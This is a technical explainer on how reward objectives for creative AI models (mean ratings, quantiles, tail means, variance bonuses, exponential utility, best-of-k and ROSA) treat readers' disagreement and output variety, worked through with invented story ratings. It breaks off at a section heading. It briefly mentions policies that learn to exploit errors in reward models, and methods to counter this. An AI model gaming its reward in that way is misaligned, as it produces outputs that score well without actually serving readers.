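# Quantile, risk-seeking and distributional objectives for training creative AI models

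## How creative models are rewarded, and what an average rating hides

Developers usually train AI models that write stories, tell jokes or draw pictures partly by giving each output a single score and adjusting the model toward outputs that score well. The score represents how much people would like the output on average. Instead of relying on that average, quantile, risk-seeking and distributional objectives use an estimate of how scores vary and give extra weight to one part of the range, such as scores from the most enthusiastic readers or for the best of several drafts.

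The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. A reward model is trained on human judgments to score outputs. It replaces human raters during training, when there are too many outputs for people to read. Researchers call the model that generates the outputs the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over the texts or images it may produce for a prompt.

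### From judgments to a reward model

Most people find it easier to compare two texts than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out in a survey for statisticians. Creativity and tone also have no single correct answer for a model to copy. Preference data therefore mostly come as pairs: an annotator sees two outputs, y₁ and y₂, for the same prompt x and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each output a hidden score r and assumes that

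P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages. In practice, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train both to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the data, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

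When a dataset contains numerical ratings, developers can fit the reward model by minimizing squared error. The number that minimizes squared error for a set of ratings is their mean. Dorka (2024) notes in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* that when some people find a response good and others find it bad, the model may predict an average between the two groups' ratings.

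Pairwise training can also hide differences in taste. Liu and colleagues note that the standard Bradley–Terry setup assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. A common extension multiplies the score difference by a reliability parameter for each annotator. The model can then represent some annotators as more erratic than others, but it can't represent opposite tastes as long as the parameter is positive.

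In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for fiction on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Readers' behavior determined the preferred story in only about 6,000 pairs, where both stories came from the Chinese site Douban and the one with the higher readership counted as preferred. In about 30,000 pairs, a human story was preferred over a version that a language model had rewritten to weaken it. In about 10,000 more, a continuation by a model that had seen the human original was preferred over one by a model that had not. A language model chose the preferred story in the remaining pairs.

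On a test of picking the preferred story out of four, where guessing would score 25%, the best existing model scored 66.3% and the paper's model scored 75.0%. People verified the test's answers, many of which language models had proposed. These are respectable scores for a subjective task. But each pair records only a winner and a loser, so it doesn't show how much readers disagreed about either story.

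Newer reward models can produce reasons as well as scores. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains one to compare two continuations of a story, choose the better one and explain why. The model is trained to match human preferences and the consensus of stronger "teacher" models, so it still learns a shared standard of quality.

### Three stories and ten readers

A small invented example shows what a shared verdict can hide. Ten readers rate three stories from 1 to 10.

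| Story | Ratings | Mean | Readers who gave a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten 7s | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | three 10s, seven 5s | 6.5 | 3 |
| C | three 10s, seven 1s | 3.7 | 3 |

Story A has the highest mean reward. Everyone likes it, but no one loves it. Story B's mean is half a point lower, even though three people gave it the top mark. Story C has as many admirers as B, but its mean is far lower.

Pairwise choices hide something else. If the same readers compare the stories two at a time, A beats B by seven votes to three, and A beats C by seven votes to three as well. Fitted to those two match-ups alone, Bradley–Terry puts B and C the same 0.85 points below A, even though seven readers found B middling and C dreadful. (Pooled over many match-ups, the fitted scores rank works much as a Borda count does, by how often each work beats the others.)

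### Raising the expected reward

Once the reward model is ready, training adjusts the policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected reward over prompts x and the outputs y that the policy produces for them. The second is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model π₀, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), so it grows as the policy makes some texts much more likely than π₀ does. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

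Developers add the KL penalty because reward models make mistakes. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift toward texts that exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. According to Lambert, KL penalties have become less common, and developers now leave them out of many training runs on reasoning tasks.

Summing the reward over every possible story is infeasible, so training estimates the gradient of the expected reward from samples. This gradient, called the policy gradient, equals the expected value of the product of the reward and the gradient of log π(y|x). The algorithm samples some outputs, scores them, and makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with a baseline, often the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt.

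Suppose the policy has written A, B and C for one prompt, and the reward model predicts their mean ratings perfectly. The baseline for A is the average of B's 6.5 and C's 3.7, or 5.1, so A gets a push of +1.9. By the same arithmetic, B gets +1.15 and C gets −3.05. The update makes C less likely, and the three readers who gave C a 10 have no visible effect on the result.

The long-run result is the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, which gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the three stories start out equally likely and are the only possible outputs, then with β = 1 the trained policy writes A 61% of the time, B 37% and C 2%. With β = 0.25, A rises to 88%, B falls to 12% and C nearly disappears. With no penalty, only A remains. The policy keeps writing B here only because of the penalty, since A always has the highest reward.

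### Three meanings of "reward distribution"

One response is to replace the single score with a distribution. Researchers mean at least three different things by this, and the mathematics can look identical in each case.

Spread across readers is how much people's ratings of the same output differ, as with the ten ratings of story B. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this spread by collecting 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and people often disagreed strongly. The scores of six reward models correlated less well with the average human rating on the responses that divided people most. Some of that drop would probably happen with any predictor, because an average of widely scattered ratings is less certain and tends to sit near the middle of the scale. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using these models where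 taste varies.

The disagreement among readers looks more like a difference in taste than noise. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalyzed five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 human readers, and fitted a separate preference model to each reader. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the other, mostly experts, gave more to thematic range, rhetorical variety and shifts of feeling. Some of the split may come from the material, since each dataset had its own stories as well as its own readers.

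Spread across outputs is how much rewards differ between outputs from the same policy. For example, a policy might write ten stories for one prompt, three with a mean rating of 9 and seven with a mean rating of 4. This spread would exist even if all readers agreed about every story.

Spread across outputs is distinct from output diversity, which is how much a policy's outputs for the same prompt differ from one another, by a stated measure. For example, ten stories can have ten different plots and all earn a 7, or share one plot and range from clumsy to superb.

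Much of the worry about creative models concerns diversity. Jiang and colleagues also sampled 50 responses per prompt from individual models and compared them using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity was above 0.8. That figure doesn't use human ratings, and Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that it lacks a fair comparison. Even when two answers to the same prompt express different ideas, their similarity exceeds 0.8 in 20% to 32% of pairs. Pairs in the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are still more similar than this baseline, but by less than the raw figure suggests.

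Reward-model uncertainty is error in the predicted ratings that more data or a better model would reduce. Standard reward models output a single number and, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, neglect the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite dataset. One way to estimate it is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where their ratings differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight of ten reward models score a suspect response highly and the other two flag it as bad.

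More data helps to tell these apart. With enough new ratings, the ten reward models should converge, but the ten readers of story B may still disagree. Asking another thousand readers may only make it more certain that about 30% of people love the story. The spread across outputs depends on the policy, and it can shrink during training as the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring texts.

### Why the same formula can be right and wrong

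Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models gives a story three 10s and seven 5s, the same ratings as story B. Here the scores are ten estimates of one quantity, the average reader's rating, so at least three of them must be wrong. Caution makes sense because training for high scores tends to favor texts that the reward models overrate. Hahami and colleagues analyze two responses mathematically: a pessimistic one that lowers the reward when the ensemble disagrees, and an optimistic one that raises it. They recommend pessimism to keep training from exploiting reward-model errors. Their argument is a derivation, without experiments or human readers, but it seems sound for this kind of disagreement.

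The same pessimism means something different when applied to the real story B, whose 10s come from three people who loved it. There is no doubt about what they thought, so lowering B's reward because its readers differ penalizes the story for dividing its audience. Dorka proposed such a penalty for chat assistants, where it is reasonable because a single terrible answer can drive a user away. For fiction or comedy, it would push a policy further toward story A.

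A method can also combine the two kinds of spread in one calculation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) usefully measures disagreement within an ensemble separately from disagreement among human annotators. It then uses both to adjust the reward for reliability, assuming that the size of the reward's error is tied to the amount of uncertainty. That seems plausible for an ensemble, but when half the annotators love a joke and half hate it, there may be no error.

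A developer who wants to please enthusiasts might instead take an optimistic approach and reward the highest scores in a predicted distribution. This moves the policy toward works that some people love if the distribution describes readers, but toward works that a few faulty reward models overrate if it describes an ensemble.

Training a model for the best of several outputs solves yet another problem. It suits a screenwriter who asks for ten drafts and keeps one, because the screenwriter can easily discard the weak drafts. A reader who receives only one story may get a weak one. And if each draft's reward is still its mean rating, the best draft among A, B and C is still A. Rewarding a policy for its best output therefore doesn't, by itself, help readers whose enthusiasm for a draft is hidden by its average rating.

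The question is when training should aim at the top of one of these distributions, and how that affects quality and output diversity. With ratings from real readers, the case for B over A is easy to understand because three people get a story they love, while the other seven get a middling story instead of a good one. The case for C is harder to understand, even though C has as many 10s as B and a rule that counts only 10s would rank them equally.

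## What each objective rewards in a single work

Counting 10s is one way to favor enthusiastic readers. Other rules give B and C different scores, and some even rank C above A. To compare these rules fairly, suppose that a developer knows every reader's rating of a story, so the reward model makes no errors. Let R be the rating of a randomly chosen reader. R then varies only because ratings differ between readers, and an objective turns the distribution of R into a single score for the story.

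Most of the formulas below come from finance and insurance, where R usually stands for a loss. A formula that gives extra weight to high values is cautious there, because a high loss is bad. The same formula is risk-seeking when R is a rating.

### Five ways to score the same ratings

The upper quantile at level τ is the smallest rating x such that at least a share τ of readers rate the work x or lower:

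Q_τ(R) = inf{x : P(R ≤ x) ≥ τ}.

With ten readers and τ = 0.9, the quantile is the ninth rating when the ratings are sorted from lowest to highest. Story A gets 7, while B and C both get 10. Economists have studied choice by quantiles since Charles Manski introduced the idea in 1988, according to *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025). The weakness for creative work is that a story with two 10s and eight 1s has the same 90% quantile as a story with ten 10s.

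The upper-tail mean averages the ratings of the most enthusiastic readers, who make up a share 1 − τ of the total:

T_τ(R) = (1 / (1 − τ)) ∫ Q_s(R) ds, for s from τ to 1.

At τ = 0.9 the scores are again 7, 10 and 10. At τ = 0.5 the formula averages the top five ratings, which gives B an 8 (three 10s and two 5s) and C a 6.4 (three 10s and two 1s). A stays at 7, between the two.

The variance-adjusted score is E[R] + λ · SD(R), where SD is the standard deviation and λ sets the size of the bonus. The standard deviations are 0 for A, 2.3 for B and 4.1 for C. With λ = 1, the scores are 7.0, 8.8 and 7.8, so C scores higher than A even though seven of its ten readers gave it the lowest possible rating. With λ = 0.5, C scores 5.8, which is below A's 7.0.

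Exponential utility is (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], which is risk-seeking when β is above zero. The exponential makes high ratings count far more than low ones, and the logarithm returns the result to the rating scale. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, explain that the formula approaches the mean as β nears zero and the maximum as β grows. They apply it to the spread in reward across outputs on mathematics problems, without human readers. With β = 0.25, the three stories score 7.0, 7.2 and 6.1. With β = 1, a rating of 10 counts 148 times as much as a 5 inside the average, and B and C almost tie at 8.81 and 8.80.

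Delight probability is P(R ≥ t), the share of readers whose rating reaches a threshold t. With t = 9, it is 0% for A and 30% for both B and C. It is closely related to the quantile, since the 90% quantile is at least 9 exactly when more than 10% of readers give at least a 9. But delight probability also depends on how many readers reach the threshold, so a story with two 10s gets 20% and a story with ten gets 100%. Ratings below the threshold all count the same, so a reader who gives an 8 adds no more than one who gives a 1.

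| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 90% quantile | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% quantile | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Upper-tail mean, top half | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Mean + 0.5 SD | 7.0 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Mean + 1 SD | 7.0 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.25 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Exponential utility, β = 1 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Readers giving 9 or more | 0% | 30% | 30% |

### Why B should never lose to C

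If you sort both sets of ratings, each of B's is at least as high as the matching one of C's. B therefore stochastically dominates C, which means that for any threshold, at least as many of B's ratings reach it as C's. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, argue that a sensible way to evaluate uncertain outcomes should respect this ordering. They don't see a compelling reason to use only the mean, since quantiles also respect the ordering.

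A is rated higher than B among the less enthusiastic readers but lower among the most enthusiastic, so neither dominates the other and the choice depends on whose ratings matter more. There is no such trade-off between B and C.

Four of the five objectives respect dominance. When one reader raises a rating, no position in the sorted list of ratings goes down. A quantile is the rating at one position and the upper-tail mean is the average of the top positions, so neither can fall. Exponential utality averages exp(βR), which increases with R. Raising a rating also can't move a reader below a delight threshold.

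An objective that never falls when a rating improves may still stay the same. If the seven readers who gave C a 1 each gave it a 5 instead, C's ratings would match B's, but its 90% quantile and delight probability at 9 would not change. Exponential utility always rises when a rating does, but with β = 1 all seven improvements together add only about 0.015 points. Small errors in a reward model could easily hide that difference.

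Ties also affect how the upper-tail mean should be calculated. In *Deep Symbolic Regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) averaged all rewards at or above a quantile to train a model that searches for mathematical expressions. This works well when ties are rare, but readers often give the same whole-number rating. If a story has three 10s, three 5s and four 4s, its 50% quantile is 5, and the ratings of at least 5 average 7.5. If the four readers who gave a 4 switch to 5, their ratings are included too, and the average falls to 6.5. The integral above avoids this by averaging exactly the top half, which gives 8 both times.

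### How a variance bonus can punish improvement

The variance-adjusted score doesn't respect dominance, because it can fall when some readers rate a story higher and none rate it lower. A story with eight 10s and two 1s has a mean of 8.2 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so with λ = 1 it scores 11.8. If the two unhappy readers also gave it a 10, the mean would rise to 10 and the standard deviation would fall to zero, so the policy's reward would drop from 11.8 to 10.

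A little calculus explains when this happens. If reader i's rating rises slightly, the score changes in proportion to

1 + λzᵢ, where zᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / SD.

Raising a reader's score lowers the reward if that reader is more than 1/λ standard deviations below the mean. The two unhappy readers are two standard deviations below it, so raising their scores lowers the reward at λ = 1. C's unhappy readers are only about 0.65 below, because they are the majority and pull the mean down. Raising their scores still raises the reward unless λ is above about 1.5. The bonus is therefore harmful mainly for works that most people love and a few people hate.

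A smaller λ reduces the problem, but *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) shows that no positive λ is safe for every distribution. The insurance mathematics textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) gives a safe limit of 1/√3, or about 0.58, but this is correct only for its worked example, in which a quarter of the outcomes are low. With n readers the limit is 1/√(n − 1), which is one third for ten readers and about 0.03 for a thousand. A bonus small enough to be safe with a large audience would hardly change any rankings.

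The bounded rating scale causes another problem because it limits how much ratings can vary around a given mean. *Under my umbrella* (Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz, 2025) derives the largest possible standard deviation, which for a scale from 1 to 10 and a mean of m is √((m − 1)(10 − m)). This is 4.5 in the middle of the scale and zero at either end, so a work that everyone rates 10 gets no bonus. With λ = 1, the highest possible score is about 11.9, for a work that 85% of readers rate 10 and 15% rate 1. Training a policy to maximize this score can therefore reward it for displeasing some readers.

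*Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.71 between the mean and standard deviation of readers' initial creativity ratings for stories. Readers mostly agreed about the best-rated stories and disagreed more about those with middling means. The paper concludes that a middling average often reflects polarization, which supports the worry about averages. However, some of the correlation probably comes from the limits of the scale, since a mean near the top leaves little room for disagreement.

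Noise in the ratings can also produce a bonus. If nine readers give a story a 10 and one enters a 1 by mistake, the score at λ = 1 rises from 10 to 11.8. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) raises a similar concern that a few annotators who differ sharply from the majority can inflate its polarization index.

Subtracting the standard deviation, as a risk-averse developer might, causes the opposite problem. If one of A's readers comes to love the story and changes a 7 to a 10, the mean rises to 7.3 but the standard deviation rises to 0.9, so the score falls from 7 to 6.4. Economists have modified the closely related variance penalty to prevent such falls, but *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) shows that some improvements still don't raise the modified score.

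Exponential utility is a better way to reward spread. For small β it is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, but it never falls when a rating rises. With β = 1, the story with eight 10s and two 1s scores 9.8, just below the 10 for a story that every rater gives a 10.

### Where to put the threshold

B scores higher than A at the 90% quantile but lower at the 70% quantile, so a developer has to decide how small a group of enthusiasts should count. Exactly 30% of readers love B, so its quantile is 5 at τ = 0.70 and 10 at τ = 0.71. The value at τ = 0.70 also depends on the convention used. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (Hamel, 2018) uses the upper quantile, which takes the higher value when a level falls exactly on a jump, and would give B a 10 at that level. Software that interpolates between neighboring ratings may return 6.5. In a training run, a small change in the predicted share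 of enthusiasts could move the reward by five points.

The upper-tail mean is less sensitive to small changes in τ than the quantile is. When τ drops from 0.70 to 0.69, B's upper-tail mean falls only from 10 to 9.8, because the average now includes a few 5s. *Loss Data Analytics* recommends the tail mean partly for this reason, and partly because a quantile doesn't measure how extreme the values beyond it are.

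Delight probability is just as sensitive to its threshold. With t = 9, B and C tie for first. With t = 7, A scores 100% and the others score 30% each. With t = 5, A and B tie at 100% and C scores 30%. The developer has to choose the threshold, because it defines what counts as success and can't be derived from the ratings.

Letting a group choose the quantile level doesn't necessarily help. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) studies groups whose members favor different levels. Combining their preferences can produce a "dictatorial" rule, where one member's preference decides the result. Each quantile depends on a single point of the distribution, so there may be no natural compromise between two of them. A weighted average of many quantiles is more flexible. The mean weights all quantiles equally, the upper-tail mean weights only the top ones, and any average with nonnegative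 weights respects dominance.

### Whether ratings can bear averaging

Averaging ratings makes sense only if a point near the bottom of the scale is worth about as much as a point near the top. A has a higher mean than B because seven readers rate it two points higher, for a total gain of 14, while three rate it three points lower, for a total loss of nine. Every objective that averages ratings weighs gains against losses in this way, wherever on the scale they fall.

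Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that treating ordered categories as ordinary numbers can reverse the ranking of two groups. They recommend models that estimate the distances between categories instead. More reassuringly, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how people use rating scales and found only mild departures from even spacing. They also reanalyzed wellbeing results from leading economics journals. Plausible changes to the spacing could reverse the sign of about 25% of the results, compared with about 60% if any spacing that kept the order was allowed.

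Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of unevenness runs from 0%, for even steps, to 100%, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. An unevenness of only about 5% is enough to make story B's mean equal to story A's, with each step above 7 worth about 1.15 points and each step between 5 and 7 worth about 0.74. They describe spacings with twice that unevenness as still fairly close to linear. Making story C's mean equal to A's would take an unevenness of more than 25%. So the ranking of A above C looks solid, but A and B are too close to rank on the numbers alone. No respacing can give C a higher mean than B, because B dominates C.

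Quantiles avoid most of this problem. They need only an order among the ratings, as *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) emphasizes, so any relabeling that keeps the order leaves the ranking of stories unchanged. The same is true of delight probability if the threshold moves with the labels. The upper-tail mean, the variance-adjusted score and exponential utility all need the distances between ratings to be meaningful. Exponential utility depends on those distances most, since with β = 1 each extra point multiplies a rating's weight by 2.7.

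None of the five formulas makes ratings from different readers comparable. If one reader gives a 10 to anything enjoyable and another saves it for masterpieces, their 10s mean different things, but a quantile treats them as equal, just as a mean does.

### Floors and blends

A developer could break the tie between B and C by setting a floor on a lower quantile. The developer would accept a story only if no more than 20% of readers rate it below 4, then choose the accepted story with the highest 90% quantile. C fails because 70% of its readers rate it below 4. B passes and has a higher 90% quantile than A. Financial regulators use the same method. Hamel describes how a risk measure corresponds to a set of acceptable positions, and how a position is acceptable under a quantile-based measure when the chance of a loss is small enough.

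The floor also doesn't measure how unhappy the least happy readers are. The story with eight 10s and two 1s passes, and it would still pass if those two readers found it deeply upsetting, because the scale has nothing lower than 1. Requiring a minimum average among the least happy fifth of readers would at least distinguish 3s from 1s. Both versions have a sharp cutoff, so a story with 21% unhappy readers gets nothing while one with 20% can win.

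A blend avoids the sharp line. Han and colleagues identify a family of formulas that combine the mean with a measure of spread and never fall when an outcome rises. One member is

(1 − λ) · E[R] + λ · T_τ(R), with λ between 0 and 1.

The bonus here is the gap between the upper-tail mean and the ordinary mean. Unlike the standard deviation, this gap can't exceed the distance from the mean to the highest rating, so the total stays within the scale. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9, A scores 7.0, B 8.25 and C 6.85. The story with eight 10s and two 1s scores 9.1, which would rise to 10 if the last two readers also gave it a 10.

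The blend looks like the best of these options for a developer who wants to reward B without rewarding C. The choice of λ still matters, because C reaches 7.5 and overtakes A at λ = 0.6. Adding a floor would prevent this.

### Counting every reader or letting readers choose

Every rating affects the mean, which is its strength. The mean equals the expected rating from a randomly chosen reader, so it is a natural target when people get a story without choosing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the example of a college admissions chatbot to show why the size of each person's gain or loss matters. Most of the chatbot's users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on users' pairwise choices learns to favor those answers,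 which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the aid.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the grant information 80% of users rate the answer 8 and the other 20% rate it 1. With the information, the majority rate it 7 and the minority rate it 8. The mean rises from 6.6 to 7.2, so maximizing the mean favors including the information. The 90% quantile is 8 either way. The share of users giving at least an 8 falls from 80% to 20%, so maximizing delight probability favors leaving the information out. An upper-tail objective therefore may not protect a minority with a lot to lose.

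The mean gives this protection only if a few large losses produce large differences in ratings. Using the mean also assumes that one reader's gain can make up for another's loss, and that everyone whose rating counts would have to read the work.

That last assumption is often wrong for fiction and comedy. Most people who would dislike a novel never pick it up, and those who do usually put it down. A low rating matters less when readers can choose, because they can do something else instead. Suppose each reader has an alternative worth 7. A is then worth 7 to everyone. B is worth 10 to three readers, and the other seven take their alternative, so the average is 7.9. C also averages 7.9, since its seven unhappy readers leave too. Under these conditions, it is reasonable to ignore the difference between B's 5s and C's 1s.

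However, this argument requires readers to have good alternatives and an easy way to find out what they will like. If the penalty for starting and abandoning a story is more than about 1.3 points, A becomes the better choice. If readers can't leave at all, the comparison depends on the mean again. The argument also leaves out the harm a work does when it upsets people who never chose to read it.

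The argument also depends on enthusiasts finding the work. Marco and colleagues identified two groups of readers, and such broad differences in taste could help match stories with readers. But each text had only two raters in one of their datasets and three experts in another, too few to tell whether a particular work has a devoted minority. Readers are most likely to have a choice when they are offered a catalog or a set of drafts. A chatbot that answers a request for a bedtime story with a single story gives its reader much less choice, so the mean, or a blend with a firm floor, is easier to defend in that case.

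## Why rewarding a high quantile does not by itself produce variety

Rewarding the 90% quantile ranks story B above story A. The simplest policy that training can produce from this ranking is to write B every time anyone asks for a story. This suits readers who love B, but readers with other tastes never get a story that suits them.

### Why one text is enough

Let s(y) be the score that an objective gives to text y. It could be the mean rating, a quantile, a delight probability or any other single number. Without a KL penalty, training maximizes the expected score

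Σ π(y) · s(y), summed over all texts y.

This is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the highest one. A policy that always writes the same highest-scoring text for a prompt reaches that limit, so at least one of the best policies is deterministic. If one text scores higher than all others, any policy that sometimes writes something else does worse. The argument works for any s(y), however much readers disagree about each text.

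Ties leave some room for variety. B and C have the same 90% quantile, so always writing B, always writing C and alternating between them score equally well. But the objective doesn't favor alternating. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in practice training often settles on a few outcomes even when others are nearly or exactly as rewarding.

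A KL penalty preserves some variety, but for reasons that have little to do with readers' tastes. The best policy under the penalty weights each text by π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β), where s(y) replaces the mean rating. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to explain why trained models repeat themselves. Because the weight grows exponentially with reward, a modest difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability. In the three-story example with β = 1, rewarding the 90% quantile gives B and C 49% each and A 2%. The policy trained on the mean wrote mostly A and B, so rewarding the quantile changes which stories are common but adds hardly any variety.

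Two texts with equal scores keep their original proportions during training. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. So if a model starts out writing nine wizard stories for every equally good detective story, it still does so after training.

The upper-tail mean can favor a mixture of texts if the developer pools the ratings of all the policy's texts before calculating the score. Pooling gives a mixture no such advantage under a quantile objective, because a mixture's quantile can't exceed the highest quantile among its texts. Suppose every reader rates story A a 7, while 30% of readers rate story B a 10 and the rest rate it a 5. If a policy writes B five times out of seven and A the other two, about 21% of the pooled ratings are 10s, 29% are 7s and 50% are 5s. The top half averages 8.3, compared with 8.0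 for B alone and 7.0 for A alone, because A's 7s replace B's 5s in the top half. Each reader still receives one random story, though, and the average rating is only 6.6.

### Why the best of several drafts can still be one text

The max@k objective scores a policy by the expected reward of the best of k outputs. When there is one reward function r, a policy can maximize this objective by writing the same text every time, even though identical drafts waste the extra attempts. If y* is a text with the highest reward, the best of k drafts can't earn more than r(y*), and a policy that always writes y* earns exactly that. If y* is the only text with that reward, any policy that sometimes writes something else will sometimes miss y* in all k attempts, so its expected score is lower.

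In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) make this point about best-of-n training. They also show that the expected maximum is a weighted average of the policy's reward quantiles, with more weight on the higher ones. With four drafts, the top tenth of outputs gets 34% of the weight. The objective is therefore risk-seeking about the spread across outputs, but that spread disappears once every output is y*.

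Training for the best of k drafts may still preserve variety for a while. Suppose one text earns 1, all others earn 0 and the policy writes the good text with probability p. The objective is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, point out that a larger k flattens this curve near p = 1. At p = 0.9, the slope is 1 for a single draft but only 0.004 for four. Training therefore puts little pressure on the policy to lose its remaining variety quickly, although the best value of p is still 1.

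### Choosing a reader before choosing the best draft

The ROSA objective, short for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions, replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution ρ over reward functions. GX-Chen and colleagues define its main version as

J(π) = E_{x, y₁…yₙ ∼ π} [ E_{R ∼ ρ} [ maxᵢ R(x, yᵢ) ] ].

For creative work, R can stand for one reader's ratings of every possible text. The policy writes n drafts, ROSA draws a reader at random, and that reader's favorite draft determines the reward. Ordinary max@k on mean ratings averages over readers first and then picks the best draft for everyone, whereas ROSA picks each reader's favorite draft first and then averages the results over readers.

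To estimate the gradient, the algorithm samples n drafts and m reward functions and computes

(1/m) Σₖ Σᵢ [ maxⱼ Rₖ(x, yⱼ) − max_{j≠i} Rₖ(x, yⱼ) ] · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

The difference in brackets is what reader k would lose if draft i were removed. Suppose there are two equal groups of readers. One group rates text P 1 and text Q 0, and the other does the reverse. If the two drafts are P and Q, each is the only draft that half the readers like, so each gets a credit of 0.5. If both drafts are P, neither gets any credit, because readers would still have the other copy if one were removed.

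GX-Chen and colleagues prove what the best policy looks like when every reward function is binary and "one-hot". This means that each reader group gives a 1 to exactly one text and a 0 to everything else, and no two groups share a favorite. Under this assumption, Proposition 3.2 says that with m equally common groups and at least two drafts, the only optimal policy writes each group's favorite with probability 1/m. If the policy writes group i's favorite with probability pᵢ, the objective is

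(1/m) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Each term rises more slowly the larger pᵢ gets, so moving probability from a common text to a rarer one always increases the sum until the two are equally likely.

The number of drafts doesn't change this optimum, but it can affect how easily training reaches it. With many drafts, almost any reasonable mix covers every group, so the objective becomes nearly flat. The paper suggests using fewer than 2m drafts for m groups. It also offers a softer version of the objective that replaces the maximum with a weighted average favoring better drafts. This version has the same optimum for equal groups and still gives drafts credit when several succeed.

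Proposition 4.2 covers groups of different sizes. If group i makes up a share αᵢ of readers, the optimal probability of writing its favorite is

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1)), with j running over the k largest groups.

Here k is the largest number of groups for which all these probabilities are positive, and smaller groups get nothing. Suppose that 70% of readers love only P and 30% love only Q. With n = 2, the exponent is −1, so the formula gives P a probability of 1 − (1/0.7) / (1/0.7 + 1/0.3) = 0.7 and Q a probability of 0.3. With n = 4, the exponent is −1/3, and the mix becomes about 57% P and 43% Q. The mix shifts toward Q with more drafts because the majority is already very likely to find a P among them.

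Small groups can still lose out entirely. If three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of readers, the best policy for two drafts never writes the smallest group's favorite. The best policy for four drafts writes it in about 11% of drafts.

The paper's claim of diversity without a loss of expected reward holds for equal groups but not for the 70/30 case. A random reader who receives one draft has a 58% chance of liking it if it comes from the 70/30 mix, and a 70% chance if the model always writes P. With two drafts, the chance of liking at least one rises to 79% for the mix and stays at 70% for P.

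Nishimori and colleagues use the same objective, which they call ReMax, to encourage exploration when a policy is unsure which action is best. In their example, there is a 75% chance that the first action has a reward of 1 and the second 0, and a 25% chance of the reverse. With one attempt, the best policy always chooses the first action, but with two or more attempts it mixes the two. The 75/25 split represents uncertainty in the reward model, so once there is enough data to tell which action has the higher reward, the best policy becomes deterministic again. If the split came from a lasting difference in taste, mixing would remain worthwhile.

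The reward functions don't have to represent separate groups. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) scores outputs on several criteria and combines the scores using random weights. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its main objective is a special case of ROSA. On four benchmarks, Vector Policy Optimization matched or beat the strongest single-reward methods when the best of several outputs counted, and its advantage grew with the number of outputs. Random weights seem suited to fiction, since Marco and colleagues found that readers gave different weights to readability and thematic range.

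### Two tastes and a compromise

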